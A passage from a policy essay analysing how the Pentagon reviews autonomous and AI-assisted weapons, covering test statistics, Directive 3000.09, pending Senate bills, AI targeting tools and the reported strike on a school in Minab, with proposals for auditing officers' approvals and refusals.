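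Testing provides evidence that no operator could gather during an attack. Suppose reviewers will accept a weapon only if fewer than one in 100 of its attacks would hit the wrong target. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of 300 correct trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. About 300 trials without an error would therefore give reviewers 95% confidence that the weapon meets their standard. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. But these results apply only to conditions like those of the test. Thousands of trials against missiles would not have revealed that the Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

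A mistaken refusal also does less harm in weapons review than a mistaken veto of an urgent drug or an interceptor launch. The developer can improve the evidence and apply again, so the refusal often causes only a delay. If reviewers wrongly approve a weapon, it can repeat the same mistake in every later attack. In the break-even rule, *C* is therefore usually small and *L* large, which favours refusal in doubtful cases.

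Rejecting a new weapon does not always protect civilians, because soldiers who do not get it will use an older one. If a rejected missile would have hit the wrong building half as often as the missile it was meant to replace, rejecting it leads to more civilian deaths. The directive recognises part of this problem when it states that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Reviewers should therefore compare a weapon with whatever soldiers would otherwise use.

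The directive's criteria fit the part of the competence principle about how people decide. For each weapon, the officials must check specific facts, and a written file can show whether they did. The rules contain less about who is fit to decide. Operators must have certified training, and the Pentagon must maintain certification for its testers, but the three officials have vetoes because of the posts they hold. The under secretaries are political appointees and may know little about machine learning. They can rely on the working group, as a judge relies on expert witnesses, if they can recognise a weak test report.

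Requiring three approvals adds some protection. If each official independently caught half of all bad weapons, together they would catch seven in eight. But all three see largely the same file, so if the tests didn't include friendly aircraft, all three will probably miss the problem.

A weapons review cannot meet Brennan's demand that each decision be judged individually, because officials approve a weapon for a range of uses and never see the people it will later kill. A good test record does not justify a mistaken strike to someone who lost a child in it. Both the weapons review and the later decisions about targets therefore have to be competent.

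### Updates and new surroundings

Officials approve a particular system for particular uses. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially after approval. It does not specify how large the change must be.

It is especially hard to judge whether a change to a machine-learning system is substantial. Small changes to the data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, so an official may be unable to tell until someone has tested it. Wood and Hamilton explain that militaries have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

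The directive does require testing after later changes, to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. But even a small risk per update adds up. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month, and each has a 2% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss. Over three years, the chance that at least one of the 36 versions has such a fault is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%.

Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development instead of coming at the end. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could choose when to consult them. A fault found early takes little work to fix, whereas a refusal at the end forces the company to rework everything it has built on top of the fault. However, a company can ignore the advice, and advisers who have spent two years helping to design a weapon may be reluctant to find fault with it.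 Somebody else should therefore keep the power to refuse the weapon.

### Why nobody can measure the reviewers' accuracy

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A 2024 law requires periodic reports to the defence committees of Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members may therefore know how often reviewers refuse approval, but outside researchers cannot compare the refusals with the evidence.

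Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. But the secrecy also keeps the public from telling whether a review stops bad weapons or approves everything.

Even an auditor with full access would face two problems that also arise in bail court. Nobody learns how a refused weapon would have performed, and there are probably too few reviews to measure one official's accuracy. The Pentagon could get around both by having reviewers judge older weapons from their original test files, with the names removed, and comparing those decisions with the weapons' known later performance. Reviewers who approved weapons that later failed would need better training or criteria.

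In a rare outside check, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. Eisner (2026) describes its October report in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. The three officials are supposed to verify, among other things, that a weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles. Some of these projects may have been exempt from review or too early in development for one, so the finding does not prove that the officials approved a bad weapon.

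### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, and Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 review as current in an article of 23 September. So the 2023 rules are the latest available to the public.

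The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for testing and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system meets this definition if a soldier can stop its attack, and arguably even if an engineer can only correct its software after an attack has gone wrong.

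It also restricts who may hold a veto by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military relies, or prevent its use. In February, Anthropic and the Pentagon had clashed over the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A company that could switch off a weapon during a war would hold power over soldiers and civilians who never chose it and cannot remove it. But a developer may know its model's faults better than any official, which is a reason to let it object. A duty to disclose known faults to the reviewers would use this knowledge without giving the company a veto.

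Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the latest revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and wrote to the defence secretary asking what the revision would consider. Horowitz's argument is plausible for faults that make a weapon miss the enemy, but it is weaker for faults that mainly endanger civilians, because soldiers are less likely to see a weapon with those faults as unreliable.

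### What the Senate's bills would change

Congress could write the review into law so that a defence secretary could not change it alone. In June, the Democratic U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely follows their bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

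The Coons–Reed bill would write the operator's veto into law by requiring that operators keep a means to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This requirement would be hard to apply to weapons built to work without a radio link. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone can operate where jamming cuts off its controllers. Nobody can recall a drone in flight once it has lost its link, so a designer could at most make it abort after a set time or outside a set area.

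The bill keeps the two stages of review but leaves the decision to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman before fielding. Each verification would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. A fixed expiry date would catch gradual changes that nobody considered substantial. It would be less useful for a model that changes monthly, unless officials treated some updates as new systems. The under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest.

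One exception comes close to the best-decider reading of the competence principle. A weapon could operate without continuous human monitoring if the defence secretary found, after a review, that it was safer and more reliable for its purpose than verified weapons under continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and the exception would apply only if none objected within 30 days. This would replace an operator's veto over each attack with a committee's veto over the whole weapon. The committees would have more time than an operator but perhaps no more expertise, and a court might strike down their veto because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress could not veto an executive decision by itself.

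The committee's draft would also require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so an auditor can learn from them sooner. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

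None of this is law yet. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while only the committee had approved the Senate's. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

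### From weapons to targets

Much military AI sorts intelligence, suggests targets or proposes plans, and people then send ordinary aircraft or missiles. The directive applies only to weapons, so an AI tool that suggests a thousand targets can be used without the senior review that an armed drone would need. Just Security argues that the war in Iran showed AI already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that rules centred on the weapon may not cover these uses.

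The Coons–Reed bill would extend the review to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which seems to include software that suggests whom to attack. However, an exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" could exclude some of this software. The bill also grades AI tools by the privacy of their data and by how their failure would affect the mission. It grades weapons by the risk to human life, which would be the better test for such software.

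People who approve individual targets rely on other safeguards. Planners keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The list resembles a constrained override because it stops attacks on fixed grounds that an officer can check without much skill. Planners also estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, given the weapon, the building and the number of people likely to be nearby. The higher the estimate, the more senior the commander who must decide whether to approve or veto the attack.

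The no-strike list and the estimate of civilian deaths both depend on knowing what the building is. If a database labels a school as a barracks, the school will probably be missing from the list, and the planners will count its pupils as soldiers or leave them out. Even if they calculate correctly, they may expect no civilian deaths. The attack then goes to a junior commander because it appears to pose little risk to civilians.

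A similar error occurred without modern AI in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners believed the building was a military supply office. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases that planners used to avoid protected buildings still showed its old address. An intelligence officer who had information missing from the databases doubted the target and raised his concerns with colleagues, but they did not stop the attack and he had no power to veto it.

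### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school in the city of Minab. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the school had been labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It also says Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

These reports do not establish that AI chose the school. An AI tool might have suggested it based on an old record. A human analyst might have chosen it months before the war, with AI involved only in scheduling the attack. AI might also have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check them. The remedy would be fresher data in the first case, better checks before a target enters the system in the second, and a slower pace in the third.

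The pace of the attacks also doesn't show whether people approved them carefully. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if each target needed ten minutes of checking, seven people working around the clock could have checked them all in a day. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. The number of attacks matters less than whether anybody spent those ten minutes on each target and what they looked at.

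If outdated data did cause the error, rechecking the same database would have helped no more than rechecking the Patriot's screen. A recent photograph showing children in the yard would have been independent evidence. At this scale, even very good data lead to mistakes. If 99.9% of the buildings labelled as military were military, 1,000 attacks on them would still hit one wrong building on average.

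The Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. This settles who should answer for an attack, but the person who approved it may not have had the means to notice a mistake.

### What approval records would have to contain

Reviewers need a record of officers' refusals as well as their approvals to judge whether the officers approve targets competently. Suppose an AI tool proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which are wrong, and an officer refuses 30 proposals.

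| | Proper target | Wrong target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves | 962 | 8 | 970 |
| Officer refuses | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Of her 30 vetoes, 12 are correct, so her override precision is 40%, and she stops 60% of the wrong attacks. By the break-even rule, her vetoes help if hitting a wrong target is more than one and a half times as bad as sparing a proper one. If another officer vetoes 600 of the same proposals at random, he will, like her, stop 12 wrong attacks and let eight go ahead on average, but his precision will be only 2%.

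A repository of failures would show eight mistaken attacks in both cases, or fewer if some went unnoticed, so it could not distinguish a careful officer from one who was guessing. The records of target selection in the Senate committee's draft, which the Arms Control Association says cover the system's data and logic, would help to explain what the machine did. An auditor would also need to know what evidence the officer saw, how long she had it, what she decided and why. If the system records only the final list of targets, it will omit her refusals, which are the best evidence of her competence.

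Refusals should be easier to check here than in a bail court, because whether a building is a school does not depend on whether anyone bombs it. Analysts could later examine a random sample of refused and approved targets, using newer photographs or reports from the ground, without knowing what the officer decided. People and vehicles are harder to check because they move.

Armed forces could also measure officers' attention in exercises by adding schools and clinics, falsely labeled as military sites, to the proposed targets and counting how many each officer refuses. This would provide enough cases to judge individual officers without waiting for real mistakes. If hardly anyone noticed the false labels, the officers would need better information.
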